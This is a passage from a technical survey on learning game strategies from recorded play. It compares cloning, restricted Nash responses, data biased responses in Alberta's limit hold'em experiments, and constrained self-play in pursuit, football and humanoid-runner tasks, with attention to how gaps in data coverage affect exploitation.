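*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) shows that exact copying recovers an equilibrium if the experts visit every state and the copy matches how often they take each action in each state. Both conditions are necessary. The paper adapts the partners' detour to endless games and shows that when the experts leave some states unvisited, the gain from deviating can grow in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), the effective length of the game.

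Copying only how often experts visit each state can fail even when the data covers every state. In one three-state example, two experts coordinate and earn an average of 2/3 per turn. Their copies visit each state as often as the experts do but choose different actions from each other, and they lose 1 per turn. Data that recorded only the states, without the actions, would not distinguish the two pairs.

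Bergerault and colleagues also find a class of games where a small cloning error guarantees low exploitability. In these games each expert has a *dominant strategy*, which is best whatever the other players do. If ε is the cloning error, n the number of players and rewards lie between −1 and 1, nobody can gain more than

2nε / (1 − γ)²

by deviating from the copies. The cloning error here is the sum of the absolute differences between the copied and real action probabilities, averaged over the states the experts visit, for whichever player has the largest. With two players, an error of 0.001 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.4, when the largest conceivable gain is 20. With γ = 0.99 it is 40 out of 200, so long games require very accurate copies.

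The guarantee holds because the expert's strategy is a best response to any copy of the others, so a player exploiting the copies has no reason to leave the recorded states. But a player with a dominant strategy also has little reason to model the opponent, since it can use that strategy without predicting what anyone else will do.

For other games, Bergerault and colleagues add a term for how much a best response can change when the other players' behaviour changes slightly. In the worst case, the best response can change completely, even if the data cover every state. In their example, the experts rarely reach one state, so a wrong prediction there hardly affects the cloning error, but it completely changes the best response.

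### Hidden information

Cui and Du assume that both players see the whole state. *Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends unilateral coverage to one-shot games in which each player also knows something private, such as what an item at auction is worth to them. Hiding information changes which strategies form an equilibrium, and therefore what the records must cover. In one family of games with K possible private types per player, the largest coverage ratio is 4K with private information and 4K² when both players see everything. With records collected differently, the ratio can be larger with private information.

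The learner needs records that show both players' private information. An auction platform may keep such records, but a poker player's own hand history leaves out the cards that opponents folded.

Ganzfried asks whether a model will ever converge to the strategy of an opponent who never changes. A method whose model always does so is called *consistent*. An exact calculation is difficult when cards are hidden, so a common method called Bayesian Best Response draws a few candidate strategies in advance and weights each by how well it fits the observed play. Ganzfried shows that this method is not consistent even in rock-paper-scissors, where both players see every throw. If the opponent plays rock 80% of the time and no candidate plays it more than 50%, no weighting of the candidates can reach 80%.

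The method can fail even when some mixture of the candidates is exactly right. Suppose the opponent plays each throw a third of the time, and the candidates' probabilities for rock, paper and scissors are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). An equal mixture of the three gives the true strategy. But the method favours the single candidate that best explains the data, which is the first when the throws are evenly spread. After 300 such throws, that candidate has about 99.8% of the weight, and more data moves its weight closer to 100%. The best response to it is scissors, with a modelled return of 0.2 per game, but the actual average return is zero.

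Ganzfried's alternative searches all possible strategies for the most probable one. When a hand ends with a hidden card, it adds up the probabilities of every card the opponent could have held. The proof that this method is consistent assumes a fixed opponent and makes two demands on the agent's own play:

- The agent must have a set of strategies whose results, taken together, would differ for any two different opponent strategies.
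- It must keep using each of these strategies in a share of games that does not shrink towards zero.

Even if the data covers every information set, it may not be enough to identify the opponent's strategy. Suppose an opponent looks at a card that is equally likely to be red or black, says "yes" or "no", and never shows the card. If it says "yes" half the time, it may be saying "yes" only with red, only with black, or at random. Both of its information sets, red and black, come up constantly, but we could not tell from the records which strategy it uses, however many we had.

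A best response to the current model may avoid the actions that would reveal more about the opponent. In Ganzfried's experiment, this did little harm. Against 100 randomly generated opponents in Kuhn poker, the method earned an average of 0.573 per hand after 3,000 hands, compared with 0.576 for a best response to the true strategies and 0.557 for Bayesian Best Response.

### What the records alone can confirm

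If the states are fully visible, an agent can check whether the records cover a strategy it has already chosen. It starts at the opening position and looks up each action the strategy might take there. If the records contain that action, they also show where it led, and the agent repeats the check from each of those states. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines strategies as covered when the data contain every state and action they can visit. In the game with Stop, Left and Right, the best response fails this check at the first step because nobody in the records chose Right.

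The agent has to repeat this check for every new best response. Passing the check doesn't quite prove that a response is safe, because a reply that the opponent makes 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of never appearing in 100 visits to a state.

Unilateral coverage is harder to check because its definition refers to the equilibrium the agent is trying to find. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) avoids this circularity by requiring coverage of deviations from a known reference strategy, which the agent can estimate from data. However, the agent then learns the equilibrium of a modified game that penalises departures from the reference.

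The modification matters in Cui and Du's table. If the reference is always a₁ for player 1 and b₂ for player 2, the records contain every deviation from it. But the penalty is infinite for any action with zero probability under the reference, so the learner can only return the reference, which is not the equilibrium of either game. If the reference gives every action some probability, the missing entry matters again and the check fails.

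In large games, a dataset cannot feasibly cover a strategy and all deviations from it, according to *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery*. The paper's method treats coverage as a matter of degree and favors solutions whose low exploitability is more certain.

A list of actions cannot confirm dominance, because dominance depends on payoffs for combinations of actions that may never have occurred. Some questions are impractical to answer even with complete knowledge of the game. Bergerault and colleagues prove that computing the lowest exploitability compatible with a given copying error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

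*Rank Without an Oracle* (Wang, Cao and Tang, 2026) includes a check on deviations when choosing between models. Its models predict payoffs rather than an opponent's actions, but the problem is similar. Suppose a model leaves out an effect that occurs only when two players both take a certain action, which each does independently in 5% of recorded games. If one player starts taking the action every time, the effect occurs in 5% of games instead of 0.25%, so the omission contributes twenty times as much to the average squared error.

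The method first computes a solution from each candidate model. It then lists the play that each solution would produce and the play that would result if any one player switched to any fixed action. It scores every model on the whole list, using separate data reweighted to match the listed play. If any item on the list involves a combination of actions that the records could not contain, the method does not choose a model.

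Wang and colleagues show why refusal can be the right response. They construct two games that produce identical records because player 1 never takes a certain action in either. That action would earn 0.50 in one game and 0.55 in the other, and no test based on the records can identify the game more reliably than a coin toss.

In some of their simulations, the models chosen by the method left players less to gain from deviating, on average, than those chosen by ordinary held-out error. The method did worse in some individual games, and it abstained much more often when coverage was weak. It also requires knowing in advance how likely each combination of actions was to be recorded. Someone who designed the data collection would know this, but anyone using an archive of human games would have to estimate it.

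## What happened when poker programs exploited models built from recorded hands?

From 2007 to 2009, the computer poker group at the University of Alberta built opponent models from up to several million recorded hands. The group owned many of the programs it modelled, so it could play each strategy against both the model and the real opponent. It could also change the number of recorded hands, or which opponent the modelled player faced in them, without changing the modelled player.

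The game was limit Texas hold'em for two players. Each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four rounds of betting. A player can fold, call or raise by a fixed amount, with at most four bets in a round. Results are in *millibets*, thousandths of a bet. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per game, and Johanson and Bowling say a strong player can hope to win about 50. A single game's result has a standard deviation of about 6,000 millibets, so detecting a difference of 10 can take more than a million games. An agent with a bad model could therefore play many games before anyone could tell from its results that it was losing.

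The full game was too large for the group to compute best responses, so they used an *abstraction*, a smaller game that treats similar cards as identical. They sorted hands into five groups by strength in each round, which left about 6.45 billion game states. A computer could then find a best response in about ten minutes and closely approximate an equilibrium in under ten hours.

### Models made by counting

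Johanson's *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies* (2007) explains that the group built its models by recording the target program's games with all cards face up, then applying the counting method from earlier to each information set of the abstraction. Johanson compared four default policies, which were always calling, always raising, and two mixtures of calling and raising, with PsOpti4 as the target program. Always calling worked best, though the choice mattered less with more recorded games.

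The amount of data needed depended on how badly the target played. A response to Attack80, a program with serious flaws, was already winning with a model built from 10,000 games. A response to Smallbot2298, which played close to equilibrium, needed 600,000 games just to break even. A weak opponent presumably loses enough through its own errors to offset many of the model's mistakes.

Responses designed to exploit one program did well against that program and badly against almost every other. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling played seven such responses against eight programs. One of the eight, Attack60, was weak enough to lose 93 millibets per game to an equilibrium strategy, but it beat all six responses designed for other programs.

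### The restricted Nash response

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling wanted a strategy that would profit if the model was right without losing heavily if it was wrong. They imagined facing a new version of a familiar program that would play 75% of hands as before and the other 25% in some unknown way. To prepare for this, they changed the game so that a hidden random draw at the start of each hand decides how the opponent will play. With probability p, the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand. Otherwise it plays freely and tries to win as much as it can.

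The agent's strategy in an equilibrium of this modified game is a *restricted Nash response*. If p is 0, it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and if p is 1, it is a best response to the model. Later researchers have used restricted Nash responses as a baseline for neural opponent models.

For any p above 0, Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model. Let v be the value of the original game and ε the response's exploitability. In the modified game, the response earns

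p × (modelled return) + (1 − p) × (v − ε),

because the free opponent does as much damage as possible. Any other strategy with exploitability of at most ε earns at least v − ε against a free opponent. If it also had a higher modelled return, it would earn more in total, so the agent would have chosen it instead.

In their main experiment, they set p separately for each target so that the response's exploitability was close to 100 millibets per game. The table gives winnings in millibets per game for three of the seven targets:

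| Target | Equilibrium strategy against target | Restricted response against target | Best response against target | Restricted response, average over eight programs | Best response, average over eight programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 85 | 137 | 43 | −129 |
| Attack60 | 93 | 582 | 2,170 | 78 | −142 |
| Smallbot1239 | 70 | 111 | 106 | 59 | 3 |

The restricted responses generally won less than the best responses against the programs they were built to exploit, but they no longer lost heavily to other programs. Smallbot1239 was an exception, because the restricted response won slightly more against it than the best response did. A true best response cannot earn less than another strategy against its target, so errors in the model or the abstraction must have slightly reduced its winnings.

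Restricted responses also did better against unfamiliar opponents. Johanson and colleagues let a program choose among four restricted responses as it played, and tested it against two competition programs from outside the group. It won more than an equilibrium strategy did, while a program choosing among four best responses won less than the equilibrium strategy.

But the theorem concerns only the return against the model. The models in these experiments came from a million or more games in which the target played an opponent chosen to reveal as much of the target's strategy as possible. In 2009 experiments, Johanson and Bowling tested what happens with poorer records.

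### Three failures against Orange

Their target resembled Orange, a program that had won its session against two professionals at the First Man-Machine Poker Championship in 2007. Johanson had made Orange aggressive by computing its strategy for a game in which the winner receives 7% extra and the loser pays the usual amount. Phil Laak, one of the professionals, said it "was like a crazed, cocaine-driven maniac with an ax".

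Orange's aggression was a mistake, but opponents could gain little from it. No response computed in the abstraction could win more than 28 millibets per game against the version used in 2009, so any model that predicted a larger profit had to be wrong. The possible gain was also too small to offset much loss from the model's errors.

Johanson and Bowling computed restricted Nash responses for nine values of p between 0 and 1 and found three problems.

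**Relying more on the model reduced the real winnings.** As p rose, the responses earned more against the model but did markedly worse against Orange, even with a million recorded games. A higher p makes the agent optimise harder against the model because it has less reason to guard against anything the model does not predict. The agent in the constructed game had the same problem when it learned to choose Right more often.

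One way this could happen is through the default policy. Against an opponent who always calls, bluffing is pointless and betting a fairly good hand is profitable. A response to the model would therefore bet such hands in unseen states, because the model would call with worse ones. But the real Orange might fold those worse hands and raise with better ones.

**With too few games, using the model was worse than having no model.** The researchers repeated the experiment with models built from 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 games. With fewer than 100,000 games, raising p made the responses more exploitable and also reduced their winnings from Orange, which a higher p is supposed to increase. These responses did worse than an equilibrium strategy, which uses no information about the opponent.

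Johanson and Bowling compared two sets of records, each with a million of Orange's games. In one set Orange played against itself, and in the other it played against Probe, a simple program that never folds and calls or raises with equal probability. The Probe records produced useful responses at suitable values of p, but the self-play records were of no use for this method.

### Why self-play records failed

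The target, the number of games, the abstraction, the counting method and the default policy were the same in both cases. Only Orange's opponent changed, which changed the situations Orange faced. If a million games had simply been too few, the Probe records should have failed too.

A million self-play games probably contained fewer of Orange's decisions than a million games against Probe. Self-play hands can end early when either copy of Orange folds, whereas Probe keeps playing until Orange folds or the hand is over. But small samples became a problem when the Probe records fell below 100,000 games. For sample size alone to explain the self-play result, a self-play game would have to contain only about a tenth as many decisions as a game against Probe. That seems unlikely in a game with so few turns, so coverage is the better explanation.

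A response designed to beat Orange plays differently from Orange, so it leads to betting sequences that are rare or absent in self-play. In those sequences, the model has to use its default policy.

Probe's records do not have this gap, at least in the long run. Probe sometimes calls and sometimes raises wherever the rules allow, so a long enough record will include every situation into which an opponent could lead Orange. Folding would add no further situations, because it ends the hand. The only states that stay unseen are those Orange avoids through its own choices, and no response to Orange can reach them either. This resembles Cui and Du's unilateral coverage, with Orange replacing the player who keeps to the equilibrium and Probe trying everything the other player might do.

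Johanson found the same difference with PsOpti4 as the target. Even a large number of self-play games did not produce a useful response, while games against Probe did. Johanson and colleagues made the weaker claim that self-play needs "considerably more observed hands". A long enough self-play record will eventually show what follows an unusual bet, but only if the target sometimes makes that bet.

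PsOpti4 has a real weakness of this second kind. The rules allow four bets in a round, but its designers built its strategy for a game with at most three. It never makes a fourth bet, so self-play never includes one. When another opponent makes one, PsOpti4 leaves the extra money out of its estimate of the pot and misjudges its later decisions. An opponent could profit from this error, but a model built from self-play records can miss it. Such a model can also include weaknesses that PsOpti4 doesn't have.

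### Setting confidence separately in each situation

A single p cannot suit a model that is reliable in some situations and unreliable in others. The records may contain thousands of observations of the same decision early in a hand, but only one or none late in a hand. Setting p high enough to use the early data makes the agent also rely on poorly supported predictions about late decisions, and lowering p to protect against those predictions makes it ignore much of the early data.

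Johanson and Bowling's solution was the *data biased response*. It replaces p with a confidence c(I) for each information set I, based on how often the records show the opponent acting there. In the modified game, the opponent takes action a with probability

c(I) × (model's probability of a) + (1 − c(I)) × (free player's probability of a).

The agent then computes an equilibrium of this game. If the records contain no observations of I, c(I) is 0 and the opponent can choose any action at I. The agent prepares for the most damaging reply there, so the model no longer needs a default policy.

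An agent that prepares for that reply can still enter unseen states. If an entire part of the game is unseen, the agent plays roughly an equilibrium strategy there, without counting on mistakes it has never observed. It may still bet a strong hand, because that bet can be worthwhile even against an opponent who plays perfectly.

Johanson and Bowling tested four ways of setting the confidence. Each also has an upper limit, P_max, which the researchers varied much as they had varied p. With the limit at 1, the rules give these values:

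| Rule | Not observed | 1 observation | 5 observations | 10 observations | 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10-Step | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0–10 Linear | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 1-Curve | 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

With P_max at 1, the curve's general formula is n/(s + n), where n is the number of real observations and s is a constant, which the experiments set to 1. This is the weight given to the recorded frequencies when a model starts with s pretend observations, as some of the models described earlier did. The starting assumption gets the remaining weight, s/(s + n). Statisticians call this kind of starting assumption a *Dirichlet prior*.

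A modeller may have no good reason to choose one prior over another. Johanson and Bowling prove that the curve rule gives the strategy with the best guaranteed result across all Dirichlet priors worth at most s pretend observations in each information set. With s = 1, the guarantee holds as if an adversary could add one fake observation to each information set.

### Both methods in the game of Stop, Left and Right

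In the earlier constructed game, the model's 60% chance of a fold after Left is based on 100 games, but its 90% chance after Right is a guess. A free opponent would call after either choice, and the agent would lose 1 after Left and 3 after Right.

In the modified game for a restricted Nash response, the two choices are therefore worth

Left: 0.2p − (1 − p) = 1.2p − 1

Right: 0.6p − 3(1 − p) = 3.6p − 3.

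Stop is always worth 0.

| p | Left | Right | Agent's choice | Actual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.16 | −0.48 | Stop | 0 |
| 0.90 | +0.08 | +0.24 | Right | −1.8 |
| 1.00 | +0.20 | +0.60 | Right | −1.8 |

Both lines cross zero at p = 5/6, where all three choices tie. The agent stops below that value and goes Right above it. No value of p makes Left the only best choice, although Left has the highest actual return and is supported by evidence from a hundred games.

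Right still has the highest modelled return of any strategy with exploitability of at most 3, as the theorem about restricted responses guarantees. But that return depends on an invented 90%, and the theorem holds whether or not that figure is accurate.

The three-way tie is a coincidence of the payoffs and the guess. If the guess had been 85% folds after Right, Left would be the best choice for p between 5/6 and 10/11. If it had been 95%, no value of p would make Left the best choice. An agent might choose a p that works by luck, but it could not identify one from the records because which values work depends on how wrong the guess is.

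For a data biased response with the 1-Curve rule, confidence is 100/101 after Left and 0 after Right. Left is then worth

(100/101) × 0.2 + (1/101) × (−1) = 19/101,

or about +0.19, while Right is worth −3. The agent goes Left and actually earns 0.2. The other three rules also choose Left, because a hundred observations are enough for all of them and no observations are enough for none.

### Unseen states were not the only cause

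Against Orange, the 10-Step, linear and curve rules all avoided the overfitting, even with P_max at 1. The 1-Step responses still overfitted the model.

1-Step replaces the default policy with a worst-case assumption in unseen states, but still accepts the recorded frequencies everywhere else. If guesses in unseen states had caused the entire problem, 1-Step should have solved it. Some of the loss must therefore have come from situations that the records contained only a few times.

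The constructed game shows how a single observation can do this. Suppose the records also include one game in which somebody chose Right and the opponent folded, which would happen 30% of the time. The recorded frequency of folding is now 100%. The four rules give these values for Right:

| Rule | Confidence after one fold | Value of Right | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Step | 1 | +1 | Right |
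| 10-Step | 0 | −3 | Left |
| 0–10 Linear | 0.1 | −2.6 | Left |
| 1-Curve | 0.5 | −1 | Left |

Under 1-Step, one lucky fold makes Right look better than it did with the original 90% guess. Under the curve rule, the agent would choose Right only after seeing four folds in a row, which has a probability of about 0.8%. However, a response in poker covers a huge number of situations in which such a run could occur.

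Both unseen and rarely seen states caused losses in the experiment, but it did not measure how much each contributed. The rules that worked reduced confidence in both, so their success does not separate the two effects either. In practice, the difference between no observations and one may matter less than it seems, because a single observed action gives a model little information and can make its prediction more extreme.

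Johanson and Bowling also repeated their tests of sample size and source with the linear rule. With only 100 or 1,000 games, the responses gained very little over equilibrium play, but for P_max below 1 they also became only slightly more exploitable. More games brought larger gains. The self-play records now produced useful responses too, although the Probe records still produced better ones. The method could use what self-play showed about Orange without treating the rest as known, but it could not supply information missing from the records.

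### A trial against people

The group later tried the method on human players, on a website where people played for pretend money. Johanson (2016) describes the trial in *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, a doctoral thesis with the same main title as the earlier master's thesis. Several versions of the group's Polaris program had already played on the site, and the group used about a million of their games to build a single model of all the human opponents. It then computed a data biased response to that model.

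The new program won an average of 341 millibets per game over 35,839 games, with a margin of error of 59. The Polaris programs had won between 120 and 155. The new program used a cruder card abstraction than the latest Polaris, so better card grouping cannot explain its advantage over that version. The records came from ordinary play against strong programs, without a Probe to explore every betting sequence.

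However, Johanson points out that the trial was not a controlled experiment. People chose which program to play, and weaker players may have chosen the new one. The group also did not test a restricted Nash response or a plain best response on the same site, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from setting confidence separately in each situation. It does suggest that using a model of a whole population can be profitable, even though no individual plays exactly as the model predicts.

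All these models required records that included folded cards, which ordinary poker records leave out. If a modeller without such records counted only decisions from hands in which the opponent eventually showed the cards, none of those decisions could be a fold, so the model would predict that the opponent never folds. More hands would make the modeller more confident in this mistake. A data biased response would not correct it, because the confidence it assigns to the model depends on the number of observations, not on how they were selected.

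Assuming the worst in unseen states also does not limit the agent's total losses, since an opponent can still exploit it in states where it is confident. Newer methods address this by checking the finished strategy as well as the model. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, for example, Li and Huang (2026) compute a response's worst-case loss before the agent plays it and reject the response if that loss exceeds a chosen limit.

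## What happens with neural opponent models in football, pursuit and simulated robots?

The Alberta group could list every situation in its simplified poker, count what the opponent did in each one, and compute an exact best response. That is impossible in football because the players' positions almost never repeat exactly. Instead, a modeller clones the opponent with a neural network, and the agent looks for a good response by *reinforcement learning*. It plays many games against the clone and gradually shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. Wu and colleagues tested whether such a response still works against the player the clone imitates.

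### Studying an opponent without playing it

In their task, the agent receives recorded games in which one opponent, the target, played somebody else. The target's strategy is fixed. The agent can use the game's simulator without limit, against any opponent it can construct, but it can't play the target until training is over. Professional Go players and footballers are in a similar position when they study a rival's past games before a match. The simulator supplies the rules and the physics, so the agent only has to guess the target's behaviour.

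The baseline method trains a clone of the target, freezes it, and trains a response to it. Wu and colleagues gave the clone the same network design as the target and trained it until it stopped improving, so a badly fitted clone is unlikely to explain the baseline's failures. They also trained agents by self-play, in which the agent and its opponent improve together without using the records. Self-play approximates an equilibrium strategy. If a response to the clone does worse than self-play, the agent would have done better without the records.

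### Two mazes

A small maze race shows how the baseline fails. The opponent can run to an exit worth 4 or an exit worth 64, and the agent can run to one worth 1, 16 or 256. Whoever gets out first gains the value of that exit, and the other player loses the same amount. The lengths of the routes produce these results for the agent:

| Agent runs for | Opponent runs for 4 | Opponent runs for 64 |
|---|---|---|
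| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 16 | −4 | +16 |
| 256 | −4 | −64 |

In one version, the target reacts to what it sees. If the agent sets off for 16, the target runs for 4, and if the agent sets off for 256, the target runs for 64. Otherwise it stays where it is. In all the recorded games, the target's rival ran for 256, so the target always ran for 64. The clone therefore runs for 64 whatever the agent does. The best response to the clone is to run for 16, with a modelled return of 16. But the real target then runs for 4, and the agent loses 4.

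In the other version, the target is reckless and always runs for 64. The records include games in which its rival ran for 16 and games in which the rival ran for 256. The clone makes the same prediction as before and the agent chooses the same response, but this time the prediction is right and the agent earns 16.

| Method | Reactive target, modelled return | Reactive target, actual return | Reckless target, modelled return | Reckless target, actual return |
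|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the clone | 16 | −4 | 16 | 16 |
| Self-play | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Following the recorded play | −64 | −64 | 16 | 16 |
| Constrained self-play | 1 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

Wu and colleagues propose a method called *constrained self-play*. Its settings were the same in both mazes, so the difference in its behaviour came from the records alone.

The safe exit in the reactive maze, worth 1, was also missing from the records, and an agent that never left recorded play would have lost 64. The baseline's error was therefore going somewhere that was safe only if the clone was right, rather than going somewhere new.

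### The worst opponent that fits the records

Wu and colleagues start from the set of all opponents that behave exactly like the target in every recorded state. In unseen states, these opponents can do anything. The agent chooses the strategy π with the highest return against the most damaging opponent μ in that set:

max over π of min over μ of J(π, μ),

where J is the agent's return. To see what this does, split each game at the moment when play first leaves the recorded states. Until then, every opponent in the set acts just as the target would, so the return from that part of the game, J_D, is the same for all of them. Only the return from the rest of the game, J_F, depends on which opponent the agent meets. If β is the target's real strategy, the agent is therefore maximising

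J_D(π, β) + min over μ of J_F(π, μ).

The agent trusts the target's recorded weaknesses and assumes that the target will play as harmfully as possible once play leaves the records. The target belongs to the set, so it can't do more damage than the worst opponent in it. The actual return is therefore at least as high as the modelled return, and the gap computed by the earlier recursion can't be negative.

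In a zero-sum game, this objective ranges from equilibrium play to exploitation, depending on how much the records cover. With no records, the set contains every opponent, and the agent plays an equilibrium strategy. If the records cover everything the target might do, only the target remains in the set, and the agent plays a best response to it. Each new record can only remove opponents from the set, so the guaranteed return never drops below the value of the game.

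### Risk-free deviation

In the game of Stop, Left and Right, an agent with this objective chooses Left, for a return of 0.2, because the records contain nothing about Right. Right wins 1 if the opponent folds but loses 3 if the opponent calls.

Now change the payoff on a call from −3 to +0.3. Right is worth at least 0.3 whatever the opponent does, which beats Left, so the agent should go Right without any evidence about how the opponent replies. If the real opponent folds 30% of the time, the agent earns

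0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51.

Wu and colleagues call this *risk-free deviation*. The agent leaves the recorded situations because even the worst outcome outside them is better than what it could get within them. A rule that kept the agent to recorded situations would limit it to 0.2. Running for the exit worth 1 in the reactive maze is also a risk-free deviation.

An agent can recognise such a chance only if it knows the payoffs in the unseen branch. Here the simulator provides them. An agent that also had to learn the payoffs from records would not know that a call after Right yields +0.3.

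### Training the artificial opponent

Nobody can list all the opponents that fit a set of football recordings, so constrained self-play trains one. The agent and an artificial opponent learn together. The opponent's reward is the negative of the agent's, so it learns to do damage, but it also pays a penalty for giving low probability to the target's recorded actions. The agent maximises and the opponent minimises

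J(π, μ) + C × (average of −log μ(a|s) over the recorded actions a in states s).

The average is the usual loss function for behavioural cloning, and C sets its weight. With C at zero, the method is ordinary self-play. A large C keeps the opponent close to the target in recorded states but still lets it learn damaging behaviour in other states, where a frozen clone's behaviour would depend only on how its network extrapolates. C ranged from 0.003 in the pursuit game to 10 in the mazes, so a modeller has to choose it separately for each game.

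The exact objective relies fully on the records even in situations with only one or two observations. Johanson and Bowling's 1-Step rule has the same weakness, and it overfitted in the poker experiments.

Constrained self-play may partly avoid this because its penalty is an average. If a state appears once among 10,000 recorded actions, departing from the target's behaviour there barely raises the artificial opponent's penalty, so the opponent will depart wherever that hurts the agent enough. The method beat restricted Nash responses in the pursuit game at every value of p tested, but Wu and colleagues did not compare it with data biased responses, which would have been the closer rival.

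### Pursuit

In the pursuit game, three predators chase a faster prey around two obstacles. Each time a predator hits the prey, the predators score and the prey loses points. The agent controlled one side, and a fixed, already trained program controlled the other. The records came from 10 games in which the target faced a random player, 100 games against a random player, or 100 games against a skilled one. Higher scores are better:

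| Agent's training | Prey, 10 random | Prey, 100 random | Prey, 100 skilled | Predators, 10 random | Predators, 100 random | Predators, 100 skilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained self-play | −16.7 | −17.5 | −17.1 | 34.6 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Response to the clone | −29.8 | −21.8 | −18.5 | 21.3 | 25.2 | 27.8 |
| Self-play without records | −17.6 | −17.6 | −17.6 | 29.7 | 29.7 | 29.7 |
| Training against the real target | −16.0 | −16.0 | −16.0 | 34.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 |

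The response to the clone scored below self-play in all six columns. The shortfalls with the skilled records, 0.9 and 1.9 points, are within the margins of error, but those with the random records are large. As in poker with too few recorded hands, an agent that used the model did worse than one without a model.

Constrained self-play beat the response to the clone every time, but its advantage over self-play depended on which side it played. As the predators, it gained 4 to 5 points over self-play and did about as well as an agent trained against the real target. As the prey, it gained at most 0.9, which was within the 1.5 margin on the self-play score. Even training against the real target gained only 1.6 on that side, so there was little to exploit, and the method's main benefit was avoiding the losses of the response to the clone.

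### A runner and four football drills

The other experiments used only five recorded games per dataset. In one, a simulated humanoid robot tries to run past another that blocks its way. Wu and colleagues controlled the runner and used four blockers from separate self-play runs as targets. In the rest, the agent controlled a team in short drills from Google Research Football, a simulated version of the sport, against five targets per drill. An attacking team wins by scoring and a defending team by preventing a goal. These are the average win rates across targets:

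| Task | Constrained self-play | Response to the clone | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner against blocker | 78% | 64% | 56% |
| Three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper, agent defends | 61% | 40% | 30% |
| The same drill, agent attacks | 83% | 75% | 74% |
| Run, pass and shoot, agent defends | 59% | 47% | 46% |
| Counterattack, agent defends | 84% | 59% | 43% |

Constrained self-play had the highest win rate against all four blockers and 17 of the 20 football targets. In the run, pass and shoot drill, it tied with the response to the clone against one target. Against another, it won 51% of games, with a margin of error of 33 points, while unconstrained self-play won 57%. When the agent attacked, the response to the clone won 83% of games against one target and constrained self-play won 81%.

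The response to the clone did worse than self-play against seven of the football targets and one of the blockers, against which it won 46% of games while self-play won 59%. On average, however, it did at least as well as self-play in each of these tasks. Five recorded games were usually enough to make a clone somewhat useful, but in pursuit even 100 were not. Gaps in the records can lead to losses, but how often depends on the game and the target.

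The difference between training and testing is more consistent. In football, responses to the clone won less often against the real target than against the clone. Constrained self-play won more often in testing than in training on average, as one would expect if its artificial opponents were tougher than the real ones.

One of the runner's games shows how this happens. In the records, the runner takes a detour along the upper side of the field, and the blocker moves up to stop it. During constrained self-play, the runner starts to prefer the lower side. The artificial blocker still covers the upper side, as the penalty requires, but it also learns to defend the lower one, so the runner has to become good enough to get past a blocker that defends both. The real blocker only knows how to defend the upper side, so the runner beats it consistently, in states that don't appear in the records.

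The artificial opponent is hostile, but it also keeps changing, so the agent can't depend on one guess about the unseen states. These results therefore don't prove that the opponent has to be hostile. Training against many clones that fit the records but behave differently elsewhere might have some of the same benefit with less pessimism. Wu and colleagues did not test this.

### Why did games against a skilled player help more?

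An agent trained against the clone did better when the clone was learned from 100 games against a skilled player than from 100 against a random one. As the prey, it fell 5.8 points short of an agent trained against the real target when the clone came from the random player's games, and 2.5 points short when it came from the skilled player's. For the predators, the gaps were 9.1 and 6.5 points. In the poker experiments the order was reversed, and records of games against the random program Probe produced useful responses while records of skilled self-play produced none.

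A likely reason is that random play reaches a much larger share of limit hold'em than of the other game. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) points out that random behaviour covers actions well, but only in the states it can reach. In limit hold'em, it can reach nearly all of them. Probe chooses at random between calling and raising, so a betting sequence that needs eight particular choices from Probe will come up in about 1 game in 256, or about 3,900 times in a million games, as long as the target stays in the hand.

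A prey that takes 25 steps in random directions typically ends up about five steps from where it started, while one that runs straight ends up 25 steps away. Records of predators chasing a randomly moving prey will therefore contain few of the long chases that a prey that has learned to flee will cause. Records of a skilled prey would contain more of them, because it would already have fled in much the same way. In poker, however, skilled self-play covered the wrong states because the response to Orange played differently from Orange.

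Wu and colleagues did not measure coverage, so this explanation is partly a guess, but other experiments fit it. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* uses a bargaining game in which two players alternate offers for up to ten turns. Players could gain 2.40 by deviating from the method's final strategies when it learned from 1,000 recorded games of random play, and 1.10 when it learned from 1,000 games of equilibrium play. The ratio was similar with 500 and 2,000 games.

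Randomness also doesn't seem to help for its own sake. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) studied learned scheduling, which involves no opponent, and mixed random choices into records of rule-based schedules. Only the mixture with the poorest coverage produced significantly worse results than purely random records.

Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*. They computed best responses from shared records of both players' current strategies, added the responses to the players' options, and repeated. In Kuhn poker, where the records covered every state, this worked almost as well as training each response through fresh play. In Leduc poker, a somewhat larger game, the records lacked states needed for the responses, and progress stalled. Making the agent fall back on its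 existing strategy where data were thin helped only a little.

They then changed how the players behaved during recording. Random choices 10% of the time helped moderately, but above 40% they made the results worse than no random choices. Having each player follow its current candidate for a best response up to half the time helped most, and brought the results close to those of fresh play. This supports the idea that records are most useful when they cover states near those a response will visit. The comparison doesn't isolate that effect, though, because both players changed their behaviour during recording, so each response trained against an altered version of the opponent's strategy.

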